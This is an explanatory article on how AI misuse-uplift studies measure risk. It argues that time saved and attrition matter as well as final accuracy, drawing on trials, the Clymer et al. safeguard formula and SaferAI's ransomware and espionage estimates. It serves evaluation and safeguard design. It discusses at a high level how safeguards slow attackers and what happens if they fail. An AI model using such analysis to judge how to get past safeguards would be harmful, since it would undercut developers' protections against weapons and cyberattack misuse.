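# Time savings and reduced effort as a form of AI misuse uplift

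## What uplift means and why it is usually measured by accuracy

Before releasing a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, developers often test whether it could help someone cause serious harm, for example with a biological weapon or a cyberattack. They try to measure uplift, which is the difference the model makes to what a person can do. A common method is the controlled trial, in which researchers randomly divide volunteers into two groups and give both the same tasks. One group can use a model and the internet. The other, called the internet-only control, can use the internet but no AI model. Experts then grade the answers.

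Suppose that in such a trial both groups average seven out of ten, but the internet-only group needs nine hours and the group with the model needs three. An accuracy comparison shows no difference, because it compares only final scores (or the shares of people who succeed) and ignores how long they took. It is less clear whether the model would have helped an attacker. Everyone in the control group finished, but they were volunteers who had agreed to complete the tasks, and a person considering an attack might give up sooner.

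### Uplift and the internet-only control

Organisations use the word "uplift" differently. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a proposed set of standards for this kind of research, contrasts four usages. RAND, an American research institute, counts any increase in human performance from access to AI. The UK's AI Safety Institute ties uplift studies to bad actors and real-world harm. Anthropic similarly focuses on weapons but gives no methodological definition, and OpenAI has used the word for how much one model version improves on another. Using AI to do the same work in a third of the time would presumably count as uplift under RAND's definition, but the other usages leave this open.

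Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) define uplift specifically for misuse in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, a study by Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights. They define it as the marginal increase in a non-expert's ability to plan or execute a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) attack, relative to public tools alone. They also warn that models may reduce the time, skill, judgment or tacit knowledge (know-how learned by doing rather than reading) that an attack demands. However, none of the study's scores measures time.

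Uplift is measured relative to public tools, which is why studies use an internet-only control. Showing that a model will produce alarming information is easy, but showing that the information matters is much harder, because much of it is already on the web. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) therefore argues that analysts should look at marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what closed models or older technologies such as web search already create. A model that supplies biological facts available on Wikipedia duplicates an existing risk. *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (OpenAI, 2024) applies the same reasoning to the design of its trial. It notes that earlier work had shown that models could provide dangerous information, but not that they made it more accessible than the internet already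 did.

A control group makes sense in principle, because without one researchers would credit the model with information that participants could have found in a library. In practice, it has become difficult to keep the control group from using AI. Search engines now have AI built into them, and *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests of AI models, suggests that researchers may need to keep control participants away from certain search engines and websites. Participants can also open a chatbot at home. Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed 16 practitioners for *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (2026), and one contrasted this with a clinical trial, in which patients in the control group probably cannot get the drug. Another pointed out that any control represents a particular earlier technology. Programmers, for example, had autocomplete before they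 had Copilot, an AI coding assistant. If control participants use AI without the researchers knowing, the measured difference between the groups will tend to shrink, both in time taken and in scores.

The principle also has a gap, because it settles who is responsible for a fact but not who is responsible for the labour of finding, checking and combining facts. Kapoor and colleagues do count ease in at least one of their own cases. People have long used Photoshop to make sexual images of others without their consent, but the researchers still judged that openly released image models pose considerable marginal risk here. This was partly because users can adapt the models to depict a specific person, and partly because non-experts find an adapted model much easier to use than Photoshop once someone has shared it. The marginal-risk approach can therefore account for saved effort. A study with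 an internet-only control can too, because researchers can compare hours as well as scores.

### Why accuracy became the yardstick

Accuracy is a popular measure partly because experts can grade it blind. An expert can mark a written plan without knowing whether its author had access to a model, and so cannot favour either group. In the Amazon study, specialists scored each plan blind between four and six times. OpenAI's graders also worked blind, using detailed rubrics. Time is at least as easy to record as accuracy, but it is harder to interpret, because volunteers in a session of fixed length may see no reason to hurry.

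A more principled objection to measuring speed is that a model can improve it without any real gain in human skill. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* warns researchers against speed and similar measures for this reason. The objection is surely right for a study of education, since a pupil who finishes an essay an hour sooner has not thereby learned more. It applies poorly to misuse, because an attack is no less harmful if the attacker learned nothing while preparing it.

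Accuracy also suits the decision developers usually face, which is whether to release a model as it stands or add safeguards first (refusals, filters, monitoring and account bans). Gupta and colleagues set a formal rule for material uplift. The difference between groups on at least one measure had to be statistically significant at the 5% level, after correction for the number of comparisons, and equal to at least a tenth of the scale on which experts scored that measure. It had to meet both conditions when participants planned from scratch with the model and when they used it to revise a plan they had already made. Among 527 participants across four kinds of weapon, only the radiological plans met the standard, and Amazon added protections in that domain and retested. The rule has the advantages of being clear and fixed in advance. But a model that halved the work of planning without changing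 the quality of the plans would show no material uplift in any of the four domains.

Accuracy scores also give a less clear threshold for concern than they seem to. OpenAI set its threshold at eight out of ten, but conceded that it is not yet clear what increase in access to information would be dangerous. A cut-off in points is arbitrary, as a cut-off in hours would be.

The accuracy comparison probably appeals mainly because it seems to show whether a model makes something newly possible. If people with a search engine reach the same result, the model was not necessary for it. That inference is sound, but it only covers what people can do if they finish the task. Estimating risk also requires knowing how many of them will finish.

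Accuracy scores can capture some time savings if a study limits how long participants can work. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), a RAND study of biological attack planning, gave each team seven weeks and capped the work at 80 hours per member. If such a cap is tight, participants who work faster have time left to improve the plan, and part of the time saved shows up as a higher score. The scores don't reflect the saving if the cap is generous or participants stop once the plan looks good enough.

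### What an equal score can hide

Measuring uplift by accuracy most obviously leaves out faster completion. An attacker who saves six hours can use them for another part of the plan or for a second attempt. The time saved may also determine whether the attacker can finish the work in a weekend or has to fit it around a job and a family for weeks.

Final scores also leave out failed attempts. They reflect only the answer a participant hands in, so someone who got it right on the first try earns the same mark as someone who threw away nine wrong versions. A wrong version takes a few minutes at a desk, but in a laboratory or on a guarded computer network it can waste materials and money, and it can attract attention. Scores can also hide how much work a participant has left to do. Walsh (2024), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, observed that under OpenAI's marking scheme a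 participant who slipped on an early step but got everything after it right would score about the same as one who found nothing correct. The first participant might be a single correction away from a complete answer.

Tedium is harder to measure, because two people can spend the same three hours very differently. One might pick through papers they only half understand, while the other asks questions and gets answers in plain language. Timing them wouldn't capture this difference either. Some trials ask participants how difficult they found the work, which is a rough substitute.

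All of these are forms of friction, meaning the time, tedium and repeated failure that a task imposes on someone who could in principle finish it. Friction affects risk mainly through attrition, when people who start a task or consider starting it give up before succeeding. Accuracy comparisons are weakest at measuring attrition. Everyone in a trial has already agreed to take part, usually for pay, so the trial can't measure whether a model leads more people to start. It only partly measures whether they would persist, because participants have different reasons for persisting than attackers do. Paskov and colleagues report that researchers cannot recruit the people they most want to study and rely on students, professionals or experts, whose motives and constraints differ systematically from those of real adversaries. If a model doubled the number of people who tried a task without changing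 each person's chance of success, the number of successes would roughly double, but the trial would show no uplift.

A model can also make a task harder by giving confident wrong answers, which novices (people with little or no training in the field) are poorly equipped to notice. It takes a trial to find out whether a given model prevents or causes failures.

### The GPT-4 system card and the two positions

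The idea that saved time is itself a risk is about as old as the public debate over these models. In March 2023, OpenAI published the *GPT-4 System Card*, which described the risks of the model it was releasing. For the section on weapons, OpenAI worked with red teamers, experts who probe a system as an adversary would. They put a set of questions to both GPT-4 and traditional search engines, and found that research took less time with GPT-4, in some cases by several hours, "without sacrificing information accuracy". OpenAI concluded that a "key risk driver" was GPT-4's ability to produce "publicly accessible but difficult-to-find information", which shortened research and put the results in a form that non-experts could understand. It thought this would most help individuals and groups without formal scientific training. The system card also says that GPT-4 continued a trend of potentially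 lowering the cost of certain steps in a cyberattack.

This is the puzzle of the two groups almost exactly: public information, equal accuracy, fewer hours. And OpenAI put the risk in the hours.

OpenAI's document is weak evidence of how much time GPT-4 saves. It did not say how many questions the experts asked or how often the saving reached several hours, and it described no random assignment. The testers were experts, whose savings may be larger or smaller than a novice's. OpenAI also cautioned that access to GPT-4 was not sufficient for building a weapon, which also takes materials and equipment, and that many of the model's answers were too vague to use or contained errors that could delay or sabotage an attempt. The red team did not try to estimate how likely anyone was to misuse the model in this way. The document does show that a leading developer regarded saved research time as a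 danger in its own right, ten months before it published a trial whose headline finding concerned accuracy.

One of two positions on this question is that equal final accuracy means no meaningful uplift. Mouton and colleagues come close to it. They set out to learn whether a model made attack planning more effective or more efficient, scored the finished plans for viability, and found no statistically significant difference. The troubling outputs they saw "generally mirror information readily available on the internet", which they took as a sign that the models did not substantially increase the risk. The best argument for this position is that the main obstacles lie elsewhere. OpenAI remarked in 2024 that a quick search could already turn up step-by-step methods for creating biological threats, yet bioterrorism was still rare, so the real obstacles were more likely to be laboratory access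 and expertise. If people fail in the laboratory, saving a few hours of research will hardly matter. Nor will it matter to someone determined enough to spend a year on the project.

The other position is that most would-be attackers never reach the final state that the accuracy comparison describes, so anything that brings it closer adds to the risk. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) builds this into its estimate of risk, which depends on how much time an attempt takes to succeed and how much time novices are willing to spend on it. It does this to work out how far safeguards dissuade people by making a model slow and awkward to misuse. A developer who believes that safeguards put attackers off by adding a week of work can't easily hold that a model which removes a week of work makes no difference.

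The rarity of attacks is consistent with both views. If dangerous information has been available for years and almost nobody has used it, friction may be deterring people, but so may fear of arrest or the lack of a laboratory, or it may be that few people want to carry out an attack. The disagreement depends on whether some people would give up if the work took nine hours but not if it took three, and whether a model saves time at the stage where those people would otherwise have stopped.

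## How saved time can raise expected harm when final accuracy is equal

*A call for a quantitative report card for AI bioterrorism*, a forum post, argues that it makes more sense to treat capability as a cost than as something a person either has or lacks. It is responding to sceptics, who sometimes say that a would-be terrorist could eventually get from Google Scholar anything that a language model provides. The sceptics are right about people who will keep working for as long as the task takes, but for people who would give up sooner, it matters how far they get before they stop.

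Clymer and colleagues express this as a formula. They wrote it to estimate how much safeguards reduce misuse, but it works just as well for the time an AI model saves.

### A formula for risk and time

The formula starts from a misuse attempt, in which a novice with less than $30,000 available spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm in a particular way. The time-cost curve, written p(t), is the probability that the attempt succeeds if the novice spends time t on it. The distribution of time budgets, written f(t), describes how long novices will keep going before they give up. (Clymer and colleagues call this "willingness to pay", with time as the currency.) Expected harm per year is then:

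a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts per year and D is the average damage from a successful attempt. The integral is the average chance of success among novices. It weights the chance of success for someone who spends a given amount of time by the share of novices who have that time budget.

Uplift is the expected harm with the AI model minus the expected harm without it. Attempts, damage and time budgets are the same in both calculations, and only the time-cost curve changes. An AI model that saves time moves the curve to the left, so an attempt reaches each probability of success sooner. Someone who was going to stop after two months is therefore more likely to have succeeded by then. More attempts succeed as a result, even if a person with unlimited time would do equally well with or without the model.

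The published formula for risk without an AI model uses the curve for people who have one, which is evidently a misprint. Clymer and colleagues define a separate unaided curve but never use it. As printed, the formula would also compare a safeguarded AI model with the same model without safeguards, so it could never show that releasing the safeguarded version raised risk. The calculation works if the unaided curve is used instead.

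Experts on the threat have to estimate the number of attempts, the damage, the time budgets and the unaided curve. They base the aided curve on tests of the AI model's dangerous capabilities. Clymer and colleagues describe the result as a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, and they list six assumptions, some of which they concede are false:

- Novices can cause large-scale harm in this way only if they spend at least the two weeks that count as an attempt.
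- A fixed number of attempts take place each year, spread evenly over time.
- Each attempt is independent of the others.
- The AI model affects risk only through the time that an attempt requires.
- Novices make the same requests, in the same order, whether or not the AI model has safeguards, but lose more time when it does.
- Novices aim to get a fixed number of requests answered per day and gain little from any more.

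They think a developer can make all six assumptions conservative, so that errors overstate the risk. The assumptions about requests matter only for working out what safeguards achieve. The fixed number of attempts and the restriction to time matter more for uplift. These two assumptions exclude cases where, for example, an AI model gives someone the confidence to begin or makes the work less tedious without making it shorter.

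### Patient and impatient attackers

Some invented numbers show how much depends on time budgets. Suppose that no attempt has more than a 20% chance of success, however long it lasts, and that the chance climbs towards this ceiling as follows:

p(t) = 0.2 × (1 − e^(−t/τ))

The symbol τ (tau) is the number of months it takes for the chance of success to reach about 63% of its ceiling. In this example, the ceiling is 20% both with the internet alone and with an AI model, so the chance of success after τ months is about 12.6%. τ is six months with the internet alone and three months with the AI model, so the model only saves time.

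Suppose also that time budgets follow an exponential distribution with a mean of m months, so a novice who is still working is as likely to quit this month as in any other. The average chance of success is then 0.2 × m/(m + τ). Among the fifth of attempts that could ever succeed, success occurs at a rate of 1/τ and quitting at a rate of 1/m, so success comes first in a share m/(m + τ) of them.

| Average time budget | Success with the internet alone | Success with the AI model | Ratio |
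|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 5.0% | 8.0% | 1.60 |
| 6 months | 10.0% | 13.3% | 1.33 |
| 24 months | 16.0% | 17.8% | 1.11 |

If people make ten attempts a year and spend an average of two months on each, the AI model would increase successes from one every two years to one every 15 months. It would make much less difference if they spent an average of 24 months on each attempt.

If every volunteer in a trial worked for the full 24 months, 19.6% of the control group and just under 20% of the group with the AI model would succeed. Researchers would need roughly 190,000 people in each group to detect such a small difference reliably. Any realistic trial would therefore find no uplift, which would be nearly correct for people who spend 24 months. But the same AI model raises successes by 60% among people who work for two months on average. A trial that stopped at two months would have a much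 better chance of detecting uplift, because 5.7% of the control group would have succeeded, compared with 9.7% of the group with the AI model. The gap is widest after about four months, when the figures are 10% and 15%.

The effect of saved time also depends on the shape of the success curve. In the example, people can succeed at any point, but an attack in which every part must work may have no chance of success until the whole job is done. Suppose an attempt has no chance before τ months and a 20% chance from then on. For people who keep trying for two months on average, halving τ from six months to three raises success from 1% to about 4.5%. For people who average 24 months, it raises success from 15.6% to 17.6%, a similar rise to that in the earlier example. If real attacks are closer to this all-or-nothing pattern, the smooth curve understates how much saved time helps impatient attackers.

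### People who stop partway

A time budget is a good model of people who stop when they have spent long enough, but many others presumably stop at a particular obstacle, such as a failed step or a paper they cannot follow. Suppose a project has ten steps, and 80% of the people who reach each step carry on past it. About 11% finish all ten (0.8^10 ≈ 0.11). If an AI model makes each step a little less discouraging, so that 90% carry on, about 35% finish. The share who finish more than triples, although the people who finish may do equally good work in both cases.

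An AI model's mistakes can undo this just as quickly. If confident wrong answers at one of the ten steps cut the share of people who continue past it from 90% to 30%, only 12% finish.

Multiplying the same percentage ten times assumes that the steps are independent, so that someone who has completed nine steps is as likely to quit at the tenth as a beginner is at the first. But people differ in persistence, and the least persistent leave early. Suppose that half of those who start never give up, while the other half continue only 60% of the time at each step. The average at the first step is still 80%, but 50% of people now finish instead of 11%. If the AI model raises the less persistent half to 80%, the average at the first step becomes 90%, as before, but the share who finish rises only from 50% to 55%. The tripling therefore depends on friction that discourages nearly everyone a little,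 and it mostly disappears if some would-be attackers almost never give up and the rest quit easily.

### More people and repeated attempts

So far, this section has held the number of attempts fixed, as Clymer and colleagues assume. That number might well rise if attempts took less time. Some people who would never begin a six-month project might begin a three-month one. Others now give up within ten days, and faster early progress could keep them working past two weeks, when their effort would count as an attempt.

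If novices who average two months make ten attempts a year and the AI model draws in five more, expected successes rise from 0.5 to 1.2 a year. That is an increase of 0.7, compared with 0.3 if attempts stay at ten. This probably overstates the increase, because the newcomers are likely to be less committed. If they average only one month, 5% of them succeed and the total rises to only 1.05.

If a developer tries to allow for this by assuming a high number of attempts from the start, the formula also applies that number to the world without the AI model. With 15 attempts in both worlds, the estimated increase is 0.45, which is still below the true figure in either version of the example.

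Saved time also allows more attempts. Someone who fails after three months rather than six can try again in the same half-year, and for criminals who attack for money, less lucrative targets can become worthwhile when each attempt takes less time. However, an attacker can spend a saved month only once, either on taking one attempt further or on starting another, so an estimate that counts it for both exaggerates the risk.

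Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, a Google DeepMind study, that the main cyber risk of advanced AI is a steep drop in the time, money or skill needed for the most demanding stages of an attack. Finding an unknown software flaw, for instance, can take an expert months. They distinguish capability uplift, where more people become able to launch sophisticated attacks, from throughput uplift, where attacks become faster and more numerous. To track these requirements, they propose a basket of typical attacks, like the basket of goods statisticians use to measure inflation. Time to completion is one of their measures for each stage.

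Their own tests suggested that AI mainly added speed and scale. They tested Gemini 2.0 Flash, which solved 11 of 50 hacking challenges. Much stronger models have appeared since, so the result is now mostly of historical interest, but the distinction between the two kinds of uplift is still useful.

### What the cyber risk estimates attribute to AI

In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) look for the stages where AI matters by putting more weight on the probability that an attacker gets through each step than on cost. They think this probability may carry over better from one kind of risk to another. They estimate the frequency of attacks, the probability of success and the resulting harm separately, because AI can affect each differently.

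The same organisation, SaferAI, applied this method to hacking in December 2025. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine scenarios, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the best state hacking units. For each scenario, it multiplies four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the probability of success and the damage per success. The first two factors in effect replace Clymer and colleagues' fixed number of attempts, and AI can change both.

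One scenario concerns ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Murray and colleagues assume that, without AI, ten criminal groups each attack 200 small or medium-sized firms a year. Each attack has a 6.4% chance of success, and a successful attack does about $0.8 million of damage, so the expected total is roughly $102 million a year. For each step in the attack chain, they ask how likely it is to succeed given that the attacker has succeeded at the one before, so they do not assume that the steps are independent.

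To estimate how AI changes these numbers, SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, nine of whom took part. Working alone at first, the experts gave a best guess for each factor, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between them. They then discussed their reasons in an online workshop and gave a final round of estimates. The questions described an AI's ability by the hardest task it could solve on two tests of hacking skill. With ten factors and five tasks for each test, every expert answered 50 questions for the ransomware scenario alone. For the other eight scenarios, SaferAI used a language model to simulate five kinds of expert, and one human specialist checked its answers for implausible values.

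The factor that AI changes most differs across the nine scenarios. A factor that accounts for much of the added risk in one scenario may barely change in another, or may fall. The number of attempts per attacker is never the largest contributor. In the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts' most likely value for the number of groups rose from 10 to 12 with the best AI of October 2025, and to 18 with a hypothetical AI that could solve every task on both tests. Their most likely value for attacks per group rose proportionally less, from 200 to about 215 with the October 2025 AI and about 250 with the hypothetical one.

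This seems to count against the idea that faster work mainly leads each attacker to attack more often. But the finding rests largely on simulated experts, who were least reliable on this kind of question. When Murray and colleagues compared them with the human experts on ransomware, the two groups' probabilities differed by less than 6% on average, but the simulated experts' estimates of quantities such as the number of attempts were as much as 70% lower. The human experts also disagreed widely among themselves about quantities, and Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures to make decisions.

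The four factors do not isolate saved time either. A group that works faster may attack more often, but it may also get further in each attack, which would count toward the probability of success. Faster work may also bring in new groups. Murray and colleagues therefore also calculate "volume uplift", the proportional rise in attackers multiplied by attempts. It was largest for amateur phishing and for data theft by very small groups.

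The human experts who expected many more attempts said that technical work takes up most of an attacker's time and that AI could cut that time drastically. Others doubted that criminals would want to attack so much more often, since more attacks might attract attention. Some said that the hardest barrier for new attackers is getting accepted by an established criminal operation. LockBit, a ransomware group, asked new affiliates for a deposit of one bitcoin, and saving research time does not provide that money.

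### When saved time adds little

Very patient attackers gain little from speed. In the first worked example, people who persist for ten years on average would raise their chance of success only from 19.0% to 19.5%. Those who persist for a week on average would nearly double theirs, but only from 0.8% to 1.5%. A state agency might be as patient as the ten-year group, although Clymer and colleagues' formula covers only novices. In the SaferAI estimates, total risk from top-level state espionage fell with the AI of October 2025, because small drops in several factors multiplied into a large one. The simulated experts thought that the tools of the time could mislead skilled operators or get in their way, but part of the fall came from how the experts expressed their uncertainty.

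Saved time also matters less if most of a project's time goes to other work. Suppose a project takes twelve months, three of them for research and nine for waiting on materials and results. An AI model that cuts the research time by two-thirds shortens the whole project by only a sixth. If τ falls by a sixth, from six months to five, people who average two months raise their chance of success from 5% to 5.7%, instead of the 8% that halving τ would bring. This is the strongest reason to give little weight to a few hours saved at a desk when months of laboratory work follow. Those hours matter more if most people give up during the research, because saving time at that stage keeps them going.

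A step that most people fail affects uplift differently from a step that takes a long time. Suppose that only one person in a hundred can obtain the necessary materials, and that an AI model brings 35 people out of every hundred to that point instead of 11. The number of successes remains very low but still roughly triples, assuming the extra people are as good at obtaining materials as the others. Difficult later steps therefore reduce the absolute risk without necessarily reducing the proportional uplift, and only a step that nobody can pass brings the uplift to zero.

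More attempts can also lead to more arrests. In the example where the AI model draws in five extra people, failures rise from 9.5 a year to 13.8, and every failure may leave evidence or prompt defenders to fix a weakness. Someone arrested after a failed attempt cannot try again. If the time savings mostly attract careless people, the police may catch some who would otherwise have planned something more serious.

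However, shorter attempts also give the police less time to notice. Suppose that anyone working on an attack faces a constant risk of arrest of about 10% a month. Someone who works for six months has a 55% chance of avoiding arrest, compared with 74% for someone who works for three. The threat of arrest also makes speed more valuable to patient people. Those willing to spend 24 months on average can expect only about seven months before they give up or are arrested. Halving τ raises their chance of success from 10.8% to 14.0%, compared with a rise from 16% to 17.8% without the threat of arrest.

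Which effect is larger depends on how attackers get caught. If the risk of detection builds up with each week of preparation, finishing sooner reduces it. If the risk comes from particular acts, such as a suspicious purchase or a failed break-in, it grows with the number of attempts, and working faster does not help. The experts in the SaferAI survey similarly thought that speed could help attackers at a stage where the risk of detection is high, but that it matters less against automated defences.

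Developers need time to react as well. Clymer and colleagues simulated what would happen if an AI model's safeguards suddenly stopped working. In their example, the risk took three months to cross the developer's limit because attempts take time. A developer who responded within one month would therefore act soon enough, but they warn that a month would be too slow if people could cause large-scale harm within days. An AI model that shortens attempts would leave developers less time to respond.

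### Safeguards and saved time

Clymer and colleagues use the same curves to work out how much protection safeguards provide. They assume that novices eventually get the same help from an AI model with safeguards as from one without, but lose time to refusals and other barriers. If a novice would need three months to reach a given chance of success without safeguards, and the safeguards add another three, the novice needs six. They also count account bans as extra time. The UK AI Security Institute, one of the organisations behind the method, describes the combined result in *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* as a picture of how much safeguards "slow down bad actors".

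In the first worked example, safeguards that doubled the length of every attempt would lower the success rate among people who average two months from 8% back to 5%. The developer could fairly say that the safeguards had removed all the added risk. That risk came entirely from saved time, since both curves level off at 20%, so a developer who went by final accuracy alone would have to conclude that the safeguards prevented nothing. It would be inconsistent to credit the safeguards with a reduction of three percentage points without also counting the three points that the AI model added by saving time.

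Clymer and colleagues suggest that experts may not need the formula if getting past the safeguards clearly takes users more time than the AI model would save them.

A developer can avoid the inconsistency by denying that safeguards work mainly through delay. The hypothetical developer in the safety case also reports serious cases to the authorities, and fear of arrest may deter people more than losing weeks of work. Some safeguards may stop people from getting an answer at all. An hour lost to refusals may also discourage someone more than an hour of slow reading, so an hour saved on reading might not fully offset it. These are good reasons to estimate the effects separately, but the estimate should still include saved time.

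## How trials measure time, effort and persistence

To estimate a time-cost curve, researchers need to know how long people take to succeed with and without an AI model. Comparing average completion times in a trial leaves out the participants who don't finish, and on a hard task that may be most of them.

### Average time among finishers

Suppose that 100 people attempt a task without an AI model, and ten of them finish, taking ten hours each. Another 100 similar people attempt it with the model. The ten strongest finish in six hours each, and 20 others, who would have failed without help, finish in 14. The average time among finishers is (10 × 6 + 20 × 14) / 30, or about 11.3 hours. The model tripled the number of successes and saved the strongest participants four hours each, but the average rose by more than an hour, which makes it look as if the model slowed people down.

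The two averages cover different kinds of people. Random assignment makes the full groups of 100 alike, but not the ten who finish in one group and the 30 who finish in the other. The opposite bias can also occur. If a model's confident wrong answers lead slower participants to give up, the average includes only the quick ones, and the model seems to save time.

Comparing completion times is safest when about the same number of people finish in each group. *SkillLens* (2026) tested a tool for improving the "skills" that AI agents use. Nine of ten participants finished in each group, taking an average of 24.7 minutes with the tool and 32.2 without it. The researchers still warn that the comparison leaves out the two people who did not finish, and they do not treat the difference as statistically established.

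Finisher bias can also distort estimates of how long a task takes. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, rates them partly by the length of the tasks they can complete, and it measures that length by timing people. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, a forum post, points out that METR averaged only the successful attempts. METR mostly stopped people at eight hours, and they had an incentive to drop tasks they were stuck on. If a task took most people 12 hours, its recorded time would come from the few who finished in under eight.

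### Counting people who never finish

Restricted mean survival time avoids finisher bias by including everyone. Researchers choose a cut-off, L, and average the time each participant spent without success up to that point. Someone who succeeds after six hours counts as six, and someone who never succeeds counts as L. If S(t) is the share of participants who have not yet succeeded at time t, the measure is the area under that curve:

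RMST(L) = ∫₀ᴸ S(t) dt

The name comes from medicine, where the event is often death. With a cut-off of 20 hours, the average in the example above is 19.0 hours without the model and 17.4 hours with it, so the model now appears to help.

| Measure | Without the model | With the model |
|---|---|---|
| Average time among finishers | 10 hours | 11.3 hours |
| Restricted mean survival time, 20-hour cut-off | 19.0 hours | 17.4 hours |
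| Success within 8 hours | 0% | 10% |
| Success within 12 hours | 10% | 10% |
| Success within 20 hours | 10% | 30% |

Only 0.4 hours of the 1.6-hour difference comes from the strongest ten finishing sooner. The rest comes from the 20 extra successes, so the difference is not the time that a typical person saved. It also depends on the cut-off. The difference shrinks to 0.4 hours with a cut-off of 12 hours and grows to 5.6 hours with a cut-off of 40, even if nobody succeeds after hour 14.

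*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) used this measure in an eight-week laboratory trial with 153 participants and found a difference of about six days on one task. The difference partly reflects a higher success rate among participants with AI models. Participants could also work on several tasks at once, so Hong and colleagues interpret the times as a sign of efficiency across the whole workflow rather than speed on a single task.

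Researchers also have to decide how to count people who drop out. Medical researchers often treat a patient who moves away as missing from that day on, which assumes that the patient would have fared like those who stayed. In a misuse study, the same assumption would remove attrition from the results, even though the study should measure it. Hong and colleagues counted the 25 people who left early or missed too many sessions as not having completed the tasks.

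A cumulative success curve, which plots the share of participants who have succeeded by each point in time, keeps more information than any single average and is the most direct estimate of the time-cost curve. In the example, the two curves meet between hours 10 and 14, so a trial that reported only the success rate at 12 hours would find no uplift. However, these curves can depend on very few people. Only nine participants in the laboratory trial completed its core sequence of tasks, so each step in those curves represents one person.

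### Attempts and partial progress

The number of attempts a person makes shows how often they failed. A low count can mean either that they succeeded quickly or that they soon gave up, so it makes sense only alongside the success rate. A high count is also ambiguous, because a model that encourages people to try again after a failure may increase the number of attempts even though it makes each one easier.

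When few participants finish a task, comparing the furthest step each one reached can show differences that the success rate misses. Hong and colleagues had set an intermediate milestone for each task in advance, but the milestones came too late to distinguish participants who made a good start from those who did almost nothing. They therefore also divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps and estimated how much a model raised a participant's odds of getting further.

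This is probably the closest a trial comes to showing attrition step by step. However, the steps may differ greatly in difficulty, and getting further matters little if everyone then stops at the same obstacle. Speed on an early step can also be misleading. Participants with AI models submitted their first requests for laboratory materials sooner than the control group, but were no more likely to request the right ones.

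### How time limits change the result

Saved time raises scores in a trial only when the time limit is too short for some people to finish without the model. If everyone can finish a task in five hours with a model and eight without it, only the people with the model succeed within a six-hour limit, but both groups succeed within ten hours.

Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, varied the time limit in a preregistered experiment, meaning that they committed to their plan of analysis in advance. They asked 393 people to imagine themselves as city council members deciding whether to accept a company's offer to deal with water that it had polluted. Participants had seven documents of varying reliability and wrote an essay explaining their decision. They had either 10 or 30 minutes. (In a pilot without a limit, people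 took 20 minutes on average.) Some could use a chatbot running GPT-4o throughout, some only in the first or last third of the time, and some not at all. Essays earned points for valid arguments, references to the documents and judgments about which sources to trust, and lost points for errors, with these average scores:

| Access to the chatbot | 10 minutes | 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| First third | 3.80 | 4.51 |
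| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 |
| Last third | 1.86 | 5.77 |
| None | 2.75 | 5.76 |

People who had the chatbot throughout scored higher than people without it when they had 10 minutes, and lower when they had 30. Neither difference is statistically significant by itself, but the overall interaction between time and access is (p < 0.001). The evidence that the time limit changes the chatbot's effect is therefore stronger than the evidence that the chatbot raises scores at 10 minutes or lowers them at 30.

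With the extra 20 minutes, people without the chatbot added about two arguments on average, while those who had it throughout added almost none beyond the ones it had given them. A model can therefore help people who have little time but hold back those who have plenty, so a long time limit may change the model's effect as well as hide a time saving. GPT-4o is an old model, and the effects may differ in size with current ones. Everyone also had to work until the time ran out, so the experiment could not show whether the chatbot let people finish early or kept them from quitting.

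### Time at equal accuracy

Another approach is to measure how long each group takes to reach the same standard. Bono, Cheng and Lozano (2025), all Microsoft employees, did this in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Conditional Access Optimization Agent*, which tested a Microsoft assistant for administrators who manage the rules for who can log in to an organisation's systems. They reported that the assistant reduced the time taken by 43% "while holding accuracy constant".

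Researchers recruited 162 freelancers experienced in this work and randomly gave 79 of them access to the assistant. Both groups could use web searches and other AI tools, so the trial measured what the assistant added beyond those resources. Participants merged overlapping rules, looked for missing protections, planned the gradual rollout of a new rule and added new users to existing rules. Anyone who completed the work in good faith earned at least $35, and the top 10% for combined speed and accuracy earned $85.

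The group with the assistant was more accurate, scoring 2.66 on average across the four tasks, while the control group scored 1.80. Bono and colleagues fitted a straight line to the control group's results, T = α + βA, where T is the time a person spent and A is their score, and used it to predict how long the control group would have needed to score 2.66. The group with the assistant took about 40 minutes, which is 35% less than the control group's actual time of about 62 minutes. The 43% saving comes from comparing those 40 minutes with the predicted time of around 70 minutes.

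The method assumes that spending longer on a task raises people's scores, and that those who stopped sooner would have improved at the same rate if they had kept going. Results from one of the four tasks, finding missing protections, cast doubt on this. The control group on average spent four and a half minutes and scored 0.15 out of 1, while the group with the assistant scored about three times as high. The published time saving implies that the control group could have matched that score with less than half a minute of extra work, which is hard to believe. More likely, many people gave up almost at once and those who stayed slightly longer did little better. Bono and colleagues adjusted for accuracy because they expected that control participants might give up quickly, but a straight-line adjustment cannot show what those participants would have scored if they had persisted.

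For merging rules and adding users, the time comparison instead included only people who answered correctly, which brings back finisher bias. About half of the control group added the users correctly, compared with three-quarters of the group with the assistant. If the additional people who succeeded with the assistant were slower than average, it saved more time than the published 45%.

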